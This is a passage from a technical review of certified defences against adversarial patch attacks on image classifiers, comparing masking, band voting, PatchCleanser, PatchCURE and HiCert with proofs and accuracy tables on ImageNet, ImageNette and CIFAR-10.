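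ImageNet has more classes, so the votes spread out more and masking should help more. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on ImageNet with a vision transformer and vertical bands 19 pixels wide.

| Patch area | Clean, no mask | Clean, with mask | Certified, no mask | Certified, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
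| 1% | 70.3% | 69.4% | 46.1% | 48.1% |
| 2% | 70.3% | 68.9% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| 3% | 70.3% | 68.5% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

Masking certified 2 to 3 percentage points more images and lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 2 points. With a 96-pixel patch, neither version certified any images. That patch touches 96 + 19 − 1 = 114 of the 224 bands, so the corrupted votes outnumber the rest, and a mask 114 bands wide would cover all the clean ones. BagNet-17 could still certify half of the ImageNette images against that patch because its cells are limited in height as well as width.

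The same study introduced CostCert, a test that guarantees the true class stays among the first few answers. It is meant for systems that show a list of likely answers, such as a shop's product search. PatchGuard's proof compares the true class with one rival at a time and gives that rival all the corrupted votes. But an attacker has to split those votes among several rivals to push the true class out of the top five. CostCert adds up the votes needed to raise them all. For the top five and a 2% patch, it certified 66.4% of ImageNet without any mask, compared with 62.2% for robust masking and 52.1% for the ordinary voting test.

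### Masking every image

Masking lowers clean accuracy only slightly because few correct predictions depend on a single block of cells. Xiang and colleagues tested this on an ordinary BagNet-17 by removing the same window from all classes, at every position in turn.

| Window removed | ImageNette: average accuracy | ImageNette: images wrong for at least one position | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-10: images wrong for at least one position |
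|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 4.1% | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| 2×2 | 95.9% | 5.1% | 85.3% | 18.8% |
| 4×4 | 95.9% | 6.1% | 85.1% | 22.6% |
| 6×6 | 95.8% | 7.3% | 84.7% | 27.0% |
| 8×8 | 95.7% | 8.5% | 83.8% | 29.0% |

Removing a 6×6 window at some position changed a correct prediction to a wrong one for only 3.2% of ImageNette images, but for 12.4% of CIFAR-10 images. This difference helps explain the lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Robust masking should do less harm than this test suggests, because it also removes the highest-scoring window of each competing class.

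There is therefore little reason to wait for a suspicious score before masking. The next table gives results for BagNet-17 on ImageNette with a 2% patch, at different thresholds. A false alarm is a mask applied to an image without a patch.

| Threshold T | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 79.9% | 22.9% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 68.0% | 0.7% |
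| 0.6 | 95.5% | 38.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.8 | 95.5% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the threshold T from 0 to 0.6 nearly eliminated false alarms, but it raised clean accuracy by only half a percentage point and lowered certified accuracy by 48 points. Certified accuracy fell because the proof multiplies every rival class's score outside the attacked window by 1/(1 − T), which is 2.5 at T = 0.6 and 5 at T = 0.8. Clean accuracy was lowest at T = 0.2, probably because the defence then masks some classes but not others.

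The published proof also has a gap when T is above 0, because it assumes that an attacker does the most harm to the true class by setting its scores in the attacked window to zero. In the 4×4 grid with T = 0.5 and the top left corner under attack, that would leave "cat" with 34 points. Its strongest window would hold 14 of them, or 41%, which is too few for it to be masked. If the attacker instead gave "cat" 1,000 points in row 2, column 2, the mask would cover the four central cells and also remove 10 clean points, leaving "cat" with 24. The certified figures for thresholds above 0 may therefore be too high. The problem doesn't arise at T = 0, because the proof already subtracts the strongest clean window.

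Masking also adds little computation. BagNet-17 took 12.1 milliseconds per image without masking and 16.6 with it, compared with 11.8 for ResNet-50 and 404.4 for band smoothing with masks.

### When the patch is larger than the mask

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, called PatchGuard's guarantees "brittle", because a mask made for one patch size gives no guarantee against even slightly larger patches. They compared it with a vote among vertical bands, using a vision transformer to classify the bands. These are the ImageNet figures:

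| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, mask for 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PatchGuard, mask for 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| PatchGuard, mask for 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Vote among bands | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |

The transformer accounts for much of the difference in accuracy, but the masking causes the zeros. A vote uses the patch size only in the proof, so the defender can check the same predictions against any size, and the certified share falls gradually as the patch grows. In PatchGuard, the mask size is part of the prediction rule. If a patch reaches 3×3 cells and sets "dog" to 100 in each, a 2×2 mask removes 400 false points and leaves 500. Since logits have no cap, the attacker can make the remainder as large as needed.

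For BagNet-17, a 6×6 mask is just large enough to cover the scores that a 32-pixel-wide patch can change. A patch one pixel wider can reach seven consecutive cells from one in every eight starting positions. The 5×5 mask for a 1% patch is large enough for widths up to 24 pixels, and the 7×7 mask for a 3% patch is large enough for widths up to 40 pixels.

Salman and colleagues list 0% certified accuracy for PatchGuard's band version on CIFAR-10 when the patch is larger than the 2×2 patch the mask was made for. These zeros mean only that the proof no longer applies, and they are too pessimistic for capped scores. A mask made for a 2×2 patch covers five bands, and a 5×5 patch touches eight, so the mask can miss at most three corrupted bands. Each of these can add at most 1 point to a rival class's score. With a small change, the proof would therefore still certify images with a large enough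 lead.

PatchGuard's remedy is to choose a mask larger than the expected patch. Xiang and colleagues tested this on ImageNette:

| Mask made for | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.2% | 89.0% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 2% | 95.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | No guarantee |
| 3% | 94.8% | 87.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| 4.5% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

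A mask sized for a patch covering 4.5% of the image still certified 86.0% of images against a 1% patch, only 3 percentage points less than a mask sized for the 1% patch.

These figures rely on a tighter proof for small patches. A mask that covers the whole attacked window and extends beyond it also removes some of the rival's clean score. In the 4×4 grid, a 3×3 mask over the attacked top left corner would limit "dog" to 5 points instead of 11, but it would also leave "cat", the true class, with 10 points instead of 20. For the 3% mask and a 1% patch, the tighter proof raised certified accuracy from 83.0% to 87.1%. Salman and colleagues' table repeats the 3% figure for smaller patches, so it probably understates what PatchGuard's larger masks can certify on ImageNet.

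Using a larger mask than necessary reduces the share of certified images more on harder data. On CIFAR-10, PatchGuard certified 63.8% of images against a 2×2 patch with a mask of the right size, 58.9% with a mask made for a 5×5 patch, and 52.8% with one made for an 8×8 patch.

Oversized masks show that a defence can tolerate an overestimate of the patch's size, at least on easy images. Underestimates remain a problem, because the mask must be at least as large as the block of cells that the real patch can reach. The patch's shape matters as well as its area, since a long strip reaches more cells than a square of the same area. For BagNet-17, the mask for a square patch covering 4.5% of the image is about 8×8 cells. It would miss most of the 3×18 cells that an 8×128-pixel strip can reach, though the strip covers only 2% of the image. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that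 underestimating the patch's size or shape undermines masking defences in general, including their own.

*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) proposes estimating the patch size from the image. The method starts with a large mask and shrinks it until the predictions become inconsistent, which is treated as a sign that the mask no longer covers the patch. The first mask must be larger than the patch, so the defender still needs an upper limit on the patch size. The method also depends on a patch larger than the mask always causing inconsistent predictions, and an attacker who knows the method has a reason to design a patch that doesn't.

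## How much accuracy is lost when each score sees only a small area?

A mask has to cover every cell the patch can reach, so narrowing the network's receptive field allows a smaller mask. But each cell's score then depends on less of the image, and the network makes more mistakes even without an attack. Certified accuracy should therefore be highest at an intermediate field size, narrow enough that a patch can't reach most of the grid but wide enough that the network still classifies unattacked images well.

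### Accuracy without an attack

In 2019, Brendel and Bethge reported that BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with receptive fields 17 pixels wide, each covering 0.6% of the image. This was about the same as AlexNet's accuracy. With 33-pixel fields, which cover 2.2% of the image, BagNet reached 87.6%. Bag-of-features models from before deep learning had reached at most 75%.

The loss is easier to see in top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class. Xiang and colleagues compared BagNet-17 with ResNet-50 on three datasets:

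| Dataset | ResNet-50 | BagNet-17 | Loss in points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 99.6% | 95.9% | 3.7 | 10 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 85.4% | 11.6 | 5 times |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 56.5% | 19.6 | 1.8 times |

The loss on ImageNette is small in percentage points but means ten times as many errors. BagNet-17 with robust masking was 0.9 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on the dataset of cats and dogs, and 3.1 points less accurate on the dataset of five kinds of flower.

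BagNet-17 ranked the correct class first for only 56.5% of ImageNet images, but in its top five for 80.5%. So for about a quarter of the images, the small squares held enough information to narrow the choice to a few classes but not to pick the correct one. PatchGuard's certified results show a similar gap. Against a patch covering 2% of the image, it certified 26.0% of images when the correct class had to rank first, and 52.9% when it only had to stay in the top five.

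Accuracy also tends to rise with field size across different architectures. In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo and colleagues plotted the ImageNet accuracy of well-known networks against their receptive fields and found a logarithmic relation, in which each doubling of the field adds about the same amount of accuracy. They conjectured that high accuracy requires a wide field, but warned that a wide field is not enough, because network depth and width, residual connections and batch normalisation also matter. For example, VGG-16, with a field 212 pixels wide, is slightly more accurate than MobileNet v1, with a field 315 pixels wide.

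The accuracy gains at the upper end of their plot cannot come from seeing more of the image. Every cell of ResNet-50 already covers an entire 224-pixel image, so ResNet-101's receptive field of 1,027 pixels adds only padding. The deeper network may make more use of distant pixels, or its extra layers may help in some other way.

BagNet allows a cleaner comparison, because its three versions differ mainly in how many 3×3 kernels they have. Without masking, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 classified 92.5%, 95.9% and 97.2% of ImageNette correctly, and 76.4%, 85.4% and 91.3% of CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the second doubling of the field added less accuracy than the first. Still, the versions with narrower fields are also smaller networks, because a 3×3 kernel has nine times as many weights as a 1×1 kernel. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), a study of tiny objects in large images, compensated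 by giving its small-field networks 2.5 times as many filters.

### The field that certifies the most images

Xiang and colleagues also varied the field while keeping the defence the same. These are their certified accuracies on ImageNette, next to the share of cells that a 3% patch can reach according to the window formula:

| Network | Cells within reach, 3% patch | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
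|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 14.1% | 88.9% | 86.0% | 82.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 7.2% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 4.9% | 85.5% | 82.8% | 79.8% |

BagNet-17, the middle size, certified the most images in every column, though with a 1% patch it led BagNet-33 by only about four images. BagNet-33 had the best clean accuracy but a larger gap between clean and certified accuracy, because a patch can affect twice as large a share of its cells. BagNet-9 had lower clean accuracy, and its correct predictions were no easier to certify. With a 2% patch, the gap was 9.0 points for BagNet-9 and 8.3 for BagNet-17, probably because the correct class leads by less when each cell sees so little of the image.

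The comparison may slightly favour BagNet-17, because Xiang and colleagues trained all the networks with a 6×6 mask, the right size for BagNet-17 and a 2% patch. BagNet-33 would need an 8×8 mask and BagNet-9 a 5×5 one.

On CIFAR-10, the best size depended on the patch:

| Network | Cells within reach, 8×8 patch | Certified, 2×2 patch | Certified, 5×5 patch | Certified, 8×8 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
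| BagNet-33 | 25.0% | 61.0% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| BagNet-17 | 13.2% | 63.8% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| BagNet-9 | 9.3% | 62.4% | 51.7% | 37.5% |

BagNet-17 certified the most images against the smallest patch, and BagNet-9 did so against the other two. Against the 8×8 patch, which covers 6.2% of the image, BagNet-9 certified nearly twice as many images as BagNet-33 despite its much lower clean accuracy. That patch can change the scores in 100 of BagNet-33's 400 cells. The proof also removes the true class's strongest remaining block, so the class may lose its scores in half the grid.

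The window formula explains why larger patches favour narrower fields. At a stride of 1, a patch of side p reaches (p + r − 1)² cells away from the border. Widening the field r by one pixel therefore puts another

2(p + r) − 1

cells at risk. Starting from a 7-pixel field, that is 17 more cells with a 2×2 patch and 29 more with an 8×8 patch. The gain in clean accuracy from the extra pixel is the same in both cases, so the larger the patch, the sooner it stops being worth the cost.

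Resolution matters because a small image has fewer pixels for each detail. A 17-pixel square spans 7.6% of the width of a 224-pixel image. The same share of a 32-pixel image is 2.4 pixels, too few to show an eye or a wheel. Xiang and colleagues note that even a person can't recognise most small squares of a CIFAR-10 image. A network for small images therefore needs receptive fields that span more of the picture, which means a patch can change more of the scores in the grid.

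Xiang and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images sixfold, which adds no detail, so BagNet-9's field spans only 1.5 of the original pixels. BagNet-9 still classified three quarters of the images correctly, probably because bicubic interpolation mixes in neighbouring pixels. Nine adjacent pixels in a row of the enlarged image depend on up to six original pixels, and 17 depend on up to seven.

In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura kept CIFAR-10 at its original resolution and trained BagCert with receptive fields of 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 pixels. A 5×5 patch can affect 8% of the cells with the 5-pixel field and 28% with the 13-pixel field. The strongest model had a 7-pixel field. Its clean accuracy was 86%, almost the same as that of BagNet-17, whose fields also span up to seven original pixels.

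The 7-pixel model was close to the best at every size of square patch that Metzen and Yatsura tested, so patch size mattered less than in the PatchGuard experiments. On ImageNet, they reported certified accuracy for the narrowest of their three receptive fields, 17 pixels, and a narrower one might do better.

### What a small square contains

Brendel and Bethge collected the squares that gave each class its highest scores. BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. It recognised book jackets mainly by their lettering, so it confused them with T-shirts and websites. Its best evidence for grooms was the place where the suit meets the neck, which also appears in photographs of many other classes.

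Cues such as the fingers holding a tench help on ImageNet's test set because its photographs resemble those used in training. BagNet may do worse on pictures from elsewhere, such as those of tench in a river, where no fingers are visible.

Some of BagNet-33's errors make sense when viewed one square at a time. Both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 classified a photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith", a green apple, because it included some pieces of cucumber. The edge of a cucumber slice looks much like the edge of an apple if nothing else is visible.

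BagNet ignores the arrangement of its squares. Brendel and Bethge tested how much VGG-16 uses this arrangement by scrambling ImageNet pictures with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which produces a new image where the same features occur together about as often but in different places. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. The algorithm doesn't work with ResNet or DenseNet features, for reasons that researchers did not fully understand, so the result may not extend to those networks.

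Researchers dispute whether networks trained on ImageNet generally rely more on texture than on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that they do not, based on experiments that suppress particular kinds of feature. Either way, local evidence can include shape as well as texture. Much of BagNet's evidence, for example, lay around object outlines.

Other networks rely on many of the same parts of an image. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 most important squares of 8×8 pixels in each image, about 13% of its area, using heatmaps to choose them. The table gives the average probability that each network still assigned to the class it had originally ranked first. A lower number means the heatmap located the evidence better.

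| Network tested | Squares chosen by BagNet-17 | Squares chosen by the best of four methods applied to the network itself |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 15% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 26% | 38% |
| DenseNet-169 | 33% | 42% |
| ResNet-152 | 37% | 48% |

BagNet's heatmaps did better in every row, although they were computed without access to the network being tested. But the deeper networks kept more of their confidence than VGG-16, which suggests that they also use relations across larger areas.

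Capping the logits reduces accuracy more when the receptive field is smaller. When Xiang and colleagues set the cap at 5 on ImageNette, BagNet-33 lost 3.1 points, BagNet-17 lost 8.0 and BagNet-9 lost 18.7. But the exact size of the large scores matters little. Brendel and Bethge replaced each of BagNet-33's scores with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and with a well-chosen threshold, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points. A threshold can still separate strong cells from weak ones, which a low cap makes equal. This helps explain why BagCert can work with scores of only 0 and 1.

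How much accuracy a narrow field loses also depends on the task. *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?* (2019) tested fields of 9, 17, 33 and 177 pixels on brain scans and found that the small fields gave comparable results. Field size mattered more for estimating age than for classifying sex. The widest field is the size the receptive field formula gives for BagNet with all of ResNet-50's 3×3 kernels restored. The researchers used instance normalisation because their training batches were small. This lets cells depend on pixels outside their nominal fields, so the study is weak evidence about truly local networks.

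### Running cost

Published timings differ widely on how much slower BagNet is than ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge report 155 images a second for BagNet and 570 for ResNet-50, which makes BagNet 3.7 times slower. Xiang and colleagues found a gap of only 3%, with BagNet taking 12.1 milliseconds per image and ResNet-50 taking 11.8.

Batch size is the likely reason. Brendel and Bethge processed 64 images at a time. Xiang and colleagues' ResNet-50 processed only about 85 images a second on a Tesla P100 graphics processor, which suggests that they ran the images one by one. A single image leaves much of the processor idle, and starting each layer's computation takes up a large part of the time. The two networks have similar numbers of layers, so they take similar times to process a single image. With a batch of 64, the processor stays busy and the amount of arithmetic determines the speed.

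BagNet needs more arithmetic than ResNet-50 because it shrinks the image by a factor of 8 instead of 32. In the last stage, ResNet-50 has 49 positions and BagNet-17 has 676. A typical ResNet-50 block there reduces 2,048 features to 512, applies a 3×3 convolution and expands the result back to 2,048, which takes about 4.5 million multiplications per position. BagNet-17 uses a 1×1 convolution in the middle instead, which lowers the count to 2.4 million. It does about half as much work at each position but has 14 times as many positions, so it does about seven times as much work in total.

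Using BagNet may barely slow a system that classifies pictures one at a time, but a system that processes them in bulk may need nearly four times as much computing.

A narrow receptive field doesn't slow a network if the grid stays the same size. BagCert's CIFAR-10 models all have a 32×32 grid, and in Bosch's 2021 timings, certification took longest with the widest field. Networks with narrower fields are faster because more of their kernels are 1×1.

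In PatchCURE, Xiang and colleagues limited a vision transformer's attention to groups of 14×2 tokens, and the model ran slightly faster than the unrestricted version. Attention compares every pair of tokens in a group, so splitting 196 tokens into seven groups of 28 reduces the number of ordered pairs from 38,416 to 5,488. Smaller groups reduced accuracy. They also slowed the model slightly, because the program has to rearrange the tokens for each group.

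Another way to save time is to process fewer squares. *Learning When and Where to Zoom with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a second network to choose which squares of a CIFAR-10 image BagNet should process. After joint training, the system processed an average of 8.5 of the 16 squares. Its running time fell by about half, and accuracy rose from 85.6% to 92.7%. But a patch could influence which squares are chosen, even far from the patch, so a certificate based only on BagNet's affected window would no longer be valid.

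### Newer networks with a narrow view

The BagNet and ResNet-50 accuracies in these comparisons date from 2019 and 2020. Ordinary networks have improved since then, partly through better training. The ready-made ResNet-50 that Karjauv tested in 2026 classified 80.3% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the one in PatchGuard.

A better network can classify images more accurately from an equally narrow view, as shown by defences that classify vertical bands of an image separately and then take a vote. Levine and Feizi's 2020 version used bands 25 pixels wide on 299-pixel images, and Xiang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 44.4% for it. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues used a vision transformer with 19-pixel bands on 224-pixel images and reached 70.3%. Each band covers about 8% of the image in both cases, so the gain of nearly 26 points came from the network and its training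 rather than a wider view. Much of the accuracy loss in the early small-field defences may also have come from the networks of the time.

BagNet-33 is still used in medical imaging. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* pairs it with a second branch that extracts global features, so the combined model is no longer local. On ImageNet, networks that can use the whole image are still more accurate. *CertMask*, a masking defence from 2025, keeps clean accuracy above 80% with a vision transformer.

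## Can a network see widely and still be certified?

In a vision transformer with global attention, a patch can change the whole score grid, so voting among its cells or masking some of them can't certify the prediction. A defender can instead hide the patch before the image enters the network. Another option is to keep the early layers local, remove the features the patch may have damaged, and let only the later layers combine information from the whole image. Either way, the proof still requires counting the masks, image strips or features that the patch can affect.

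### Masks that always cover the patch

PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, masks part of the image and gives the rest to an ordinary classifier. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the set of masks must include at least one that hides the whole patch, wherever it lies.

Take a single row of pixels, a patch p pixels wide, and masks m pixels wide that start s pixels apart. The first mask covers pixels 0 to m − 1, so a patch escapes it only by starting at pixel m − p + 1 or later. The second mask starts at pixel s. It catches every such patch, up to its own right-hand limit, if s is no larger than m − p + 1. The narrowest safe mask is therefore

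m = p + s − 1.

A defender who uses K masks in each direction, on an image n pixels wide with a patch p pixels wide, sets the stride s to (n − p + 1)/K, rounded up. For a 32-pixel patch, a 224-pixel image and six masks in each direction, s is 33 and the mask width m is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. This gives 36 square masks, each hiding 8.2% of the image, four times the area of the patch. Masks the size of the patch would hide less, but the defender would need 37,249 of them.

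In the first round, the classifier labels the image once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, as they usually do for an unattacked image, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it examines each mask that gave a label other than the most common one. It keeps that mask in place, adds every mask in the set in turn, and classifies the results. If every result matches the label that mask gave in the first round, the defence returns that label. If no mask passes this test, the defence returns the most common first-round label.

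Counting the first-round labels would not be enough, because the attacker may control most of them. If a picture of a cat has a patch on it, one mask might hide the patch and give "cat", while 34 masks give "dog" and one gives "fox". "Cat" and "fox" each appear once, so the count can't show which deserves more trust.

An image has a certificate if the classifier labels it correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in this example. Suppose an image passes, and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask M hides the patch, and under M the attacked image is identical to the clean one. The defence could return a wrong label in only three ways:

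1. All the first-round labels agree on it. This can't happen, because M gives the correct label.
2. It is a dissenting label that passes the second round. This can't happen either. One of the masks added in that round is M, which leaves a clean image under two masks, and the classifier labels that correctly.
3. It is the most common label, and no dissenting label passes. But then M's correct label is a dissenting one. Any second mask added to M again leaves a clean image under two masks, so the correct label passes and the defence returns it.

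The proof doesn't depend on the network's design, so the defender can use any classifier, but the choice affects accuracy. With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy against a 2% patch on ImageNet. With a ResNet, the figures are 81.6% and 53.0%, according to the comparison in *CertMask*. Certified accuracy differs by 9 points and clean accuracy by only 2, because the transformer is more robust to missing regions. Without a defence, the same transformer classifies 84.8% of images correctly, so masking lowers its clean accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10 with a 5×5 patch, PatchCleanser certifies 89.1% of images, compared with 47.3% for robust masking on BagNet-17.

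PatchCleanser's main drawback is that it is slow. In the PatchCURE paper, Xiang and colleagues timed a vision transformer at 191.7 images a second on one workstation graphics card, and the most robust version of PatchCleanser at 2.1. A faster version processed 12.5 images a second, but its certified accuracy was 55.1% rather than 61.1%. (Their PatchCleanser figures are slightly lower than the original ones because they trained the transformer on less data.) Fewer masks mean fewer runs, but by the formula above each mask must then be larger.

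### Strips and hidden tokens

Levine and Feizi's band smoothing also works with any classifier, but it has to run the classifier once for every band, and on ImageNet an ordinary network classifies narrow bands badly. Salman and colleagues used a vision transformer, which reduced the computation and classified the bands more accurately.

A transformer adds a code to each 16×16-pixel token that marks its position in the picture. When only a 19-pixel band of the picture is visible, most tokens are blank, and Salman and colleagues delete them before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, and accuracy hardly changes. The band touches two or three of the 14 columns of tokens, so the network processes only 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens. A convolutional network cannot skip the blank area this way.

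These are their ImageNet results against a 2% patch, with times for 1,024 images:

| Network | Band width | Spacing of bands | Clean | Certified | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 1 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 1 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 1 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 1 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 10 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

ViT-S is about the size of ResNet-50, so the first two rows come close to isolating the effect of the architecture. The transformer certified 13 percentage points more of the images than ResNet-50 did, in less than a tenth of the time.

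In the first three rows, the bands are 19 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel patch touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 bands, and the winning class needs a lead of more than 100 votes. With 37-pixel bands, the patch touches 68 and the lead has to exceed 136. Certified accuracy still stayed the same, because wider bands are easier to classify, so more of the untouched ones vote for the correct class.

The last row uses only every tenth band. By the window formula, a 32-pixel patch and a 23-pixel patch, the size needed to cover 1% of the image, can each touch five of these bands. This is probably why the certified accuracy is 36.9% for both sizes. With bands at every pixel, the same network's certified accuracy against the smaller patch is 43.8%. Using every tenth band makes the defence about ten times faster, but it can treat a small patch as if it were a larger one.

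Later defences of this kind have raised clean accuracy more than certified accuracy. In the PatchCURE comparison, ECViT has 78.6% clean accuracy and 41.7% certified accuracy, and ViP has 75.8% and 40.4%. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is much higher, at 61.1%. Each strip vote uses only a small part of the picture, whereas two PatchCleanser masks of the size in the example leave at least 84% of it visible.

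### Splitting the network

PatchCleanser repeats the whole computation for every mask, including the early layers, whose results would mostly be the same each time. PatchCURE runs the early layers once and applies the masks to their output. Masking there is sound only if the early layers are local. If they used global attention, the patch would already have reached every feature before any mask was applied.

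Xiang and colleagues therefore split the network at layer k and give the layers before the split a small receptive field. They apply PatchCleanser's double masking to the feature map instead of the image, and the layers after the split, which can use the whole map, classify each masked version. In the ViT-B transformer, which has 12 attention layers, they make the first k layers local by letting tokens exchange information only within fixed groups of 2×2 tokens, 14×1 (a full column) or 14×2 (two neighbouring columns). During training they blank out random parts of the feature map so that the later layers learn to handle gaps.

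With 14×2 groups, each of the seven groups covers the full height of the image and 32 pixels of its width, starting at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on. A 32-pixel patch that lines up exactly with a group affects only that group's two columns of tokens. In any other position it touches two groups and can change four columns, which is 56 of the 196 tokens, or 29%. In a convolutional network, the receptive fields overlap and shift in small steps, so the number of affected columns changes by at most one as the patch moves. With these groups it jumps from two to four, so the window formula has to count whole groups instead of single tokens.

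With groups of 14×2 tokens, a mask must cover two neighbouring groups to hide the damage. Six masks are enough, and the defender checks 21 single masks and pairs. Two masks side by side hide four of the seven groups, more than half of the picture. With groups of 2×2 tokens, the patch can reach a 2×2 block of groups, or 16 tokens. The defender needs 36 masks and 666 checks, but two masks hide at most 32 tokens, or 16% of the picture.

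These are results on ImageNet with a 2% patch:

| Groups | Split at layer k | Clean | Certified | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14×2 | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 14×1 | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| 2×2 | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| 14×2 | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| 14×2 | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| 14×2 | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| 14×1 | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| 2×2 | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
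| No defence | – | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |

At k = 12, every attention layer is local, and only an average and a linear layer come after the masks. This is the older approach of masking the score grid, as in PatchGuard, but with double masking instead of removing each class's strongest window. The extra runs repeat only the average and the linear layer, which take little compute, so the defence is almost as fast as the plain transformer. At k = 0, the masks come before every layer, so the defence is the same as PatchCleanser, and just as accurate and slow. Xiang and colleagues also write the last layer as L, because other networks have a different number of layers.

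With 14×2 groups, moving the split from layer 12 to layer 6 adds 3.5 points of clean accuracy, and moving it from 6 to 0 adds only 0.4. Half of the transformer's layers can therefore stay local with almost no loss of clean accuracy, as long as the later layers see widely. But even with the split at layer 0 (k = 0), the 14×2 version certifies far fewer images than the 2×2 version. No attention layer precedes the masks in that case, so group size can affect the result only through the masks, and tall masks hide much more of the picture than square ones. Most of the gain in certified accuracy comes from using small masks.

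Xiang and colleagues tried the same method with BagNet-17 as the local part. This version reached 65.4% clean accuracy and 44.1% certified accuracy, at 115.1 images a second. PatchGuard, with an older BagNet-17, reached 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified. Better training explains part of the difference, since the new BagNet-17 has 67.3% accuracy without any defence and the old one had 56.5%. The rest presumably comes from double masking. Widening BagNet's field to 45 pixels raised clean accuracy to 72.4% but lowered certified accuracy to 34.9%, as usually happens when the affected window is larger.

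Groups also determine how well the defence works against larger patches. Among the versions that Xiang and colleagues tested on patches up to 192×192 pixels, the one with 14×2 groups and k = 12 lost certified accuracy fastest, and PatchCleanser retained it best.

### Detecting an attack instead of recovering the label

The certificates so far guarantee recovery of the right label, whereas certified detection guarantees only an alert if a patch changes the prediction.

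One mask at a time is enough to detect an attack. Suppose a classifier labels a clean picture of a cat correctly under each of the 36 masks. An attacker then adds a patch that makes the classifier label the unmasked picture "dog". When a mask hides the patch, the classifier still answers "cat", and the defence raises an alert because the two labels disagree. It doesn't have to work out which label is right, which is the problem that PatchCleanser needs a second mask to solve.

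PatchCURE can run in recovery or detection mode, so the two can be compared using the same network and the same patch. With 14×2 groups and k = 12, Xiang and colleagues certified 44.2% of ImageNet pictures for recovery and 64.7% for detection. Clean accuracy was 78.3% in recovery mode but 64.7% in detection mode, because they counted an alert on an unattacked picture as an error. With a full transformer, detection reached 74.3%, at 2.5 images a second.

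The weaker guarantee is useful only if something else can take over after an alert, because an attacker who cannot change the answer unnoticed can still put up a sticker that triggers an alert every time. At a passport gate, a guard can take over, but a driverless car may have nobody available to do so.

HiCert extends detection to pictures that the classifier gets wrong under some masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* how an attacker can exploit these pictures. Suppose the classifier labels the cat "lynx" under one mask, with 40% confidence. An attacker can place a patch in the area that mask covers and design it so that the classifier also labels the whole picture and all its other masked versions "lynx". There is then no alert, because all the labels agree.

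But the attacker cannot raise the 40%, because the mask hides the patch. HiCert therefore also raises an alert when a masked version agrees with the whole picture but has a confidence below a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 80% catches the attack. If the attacker aims for any label other than "lynx", that masked version disagrees with the whole picture and triggers the usual alert. HiCert certifies a picture if every masked version with a wrong label has a confidence below the threshold.

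The drawback is more false alarms. These results are for ImageNet, with a 2% patch and a classifier that has 82.5% clean accuracy. A threshold of 0 is ordinary one-mask detection.

| Threshold | Certified for detection | Correct clean pictures that trigger an alert | Pictures classified correctly without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
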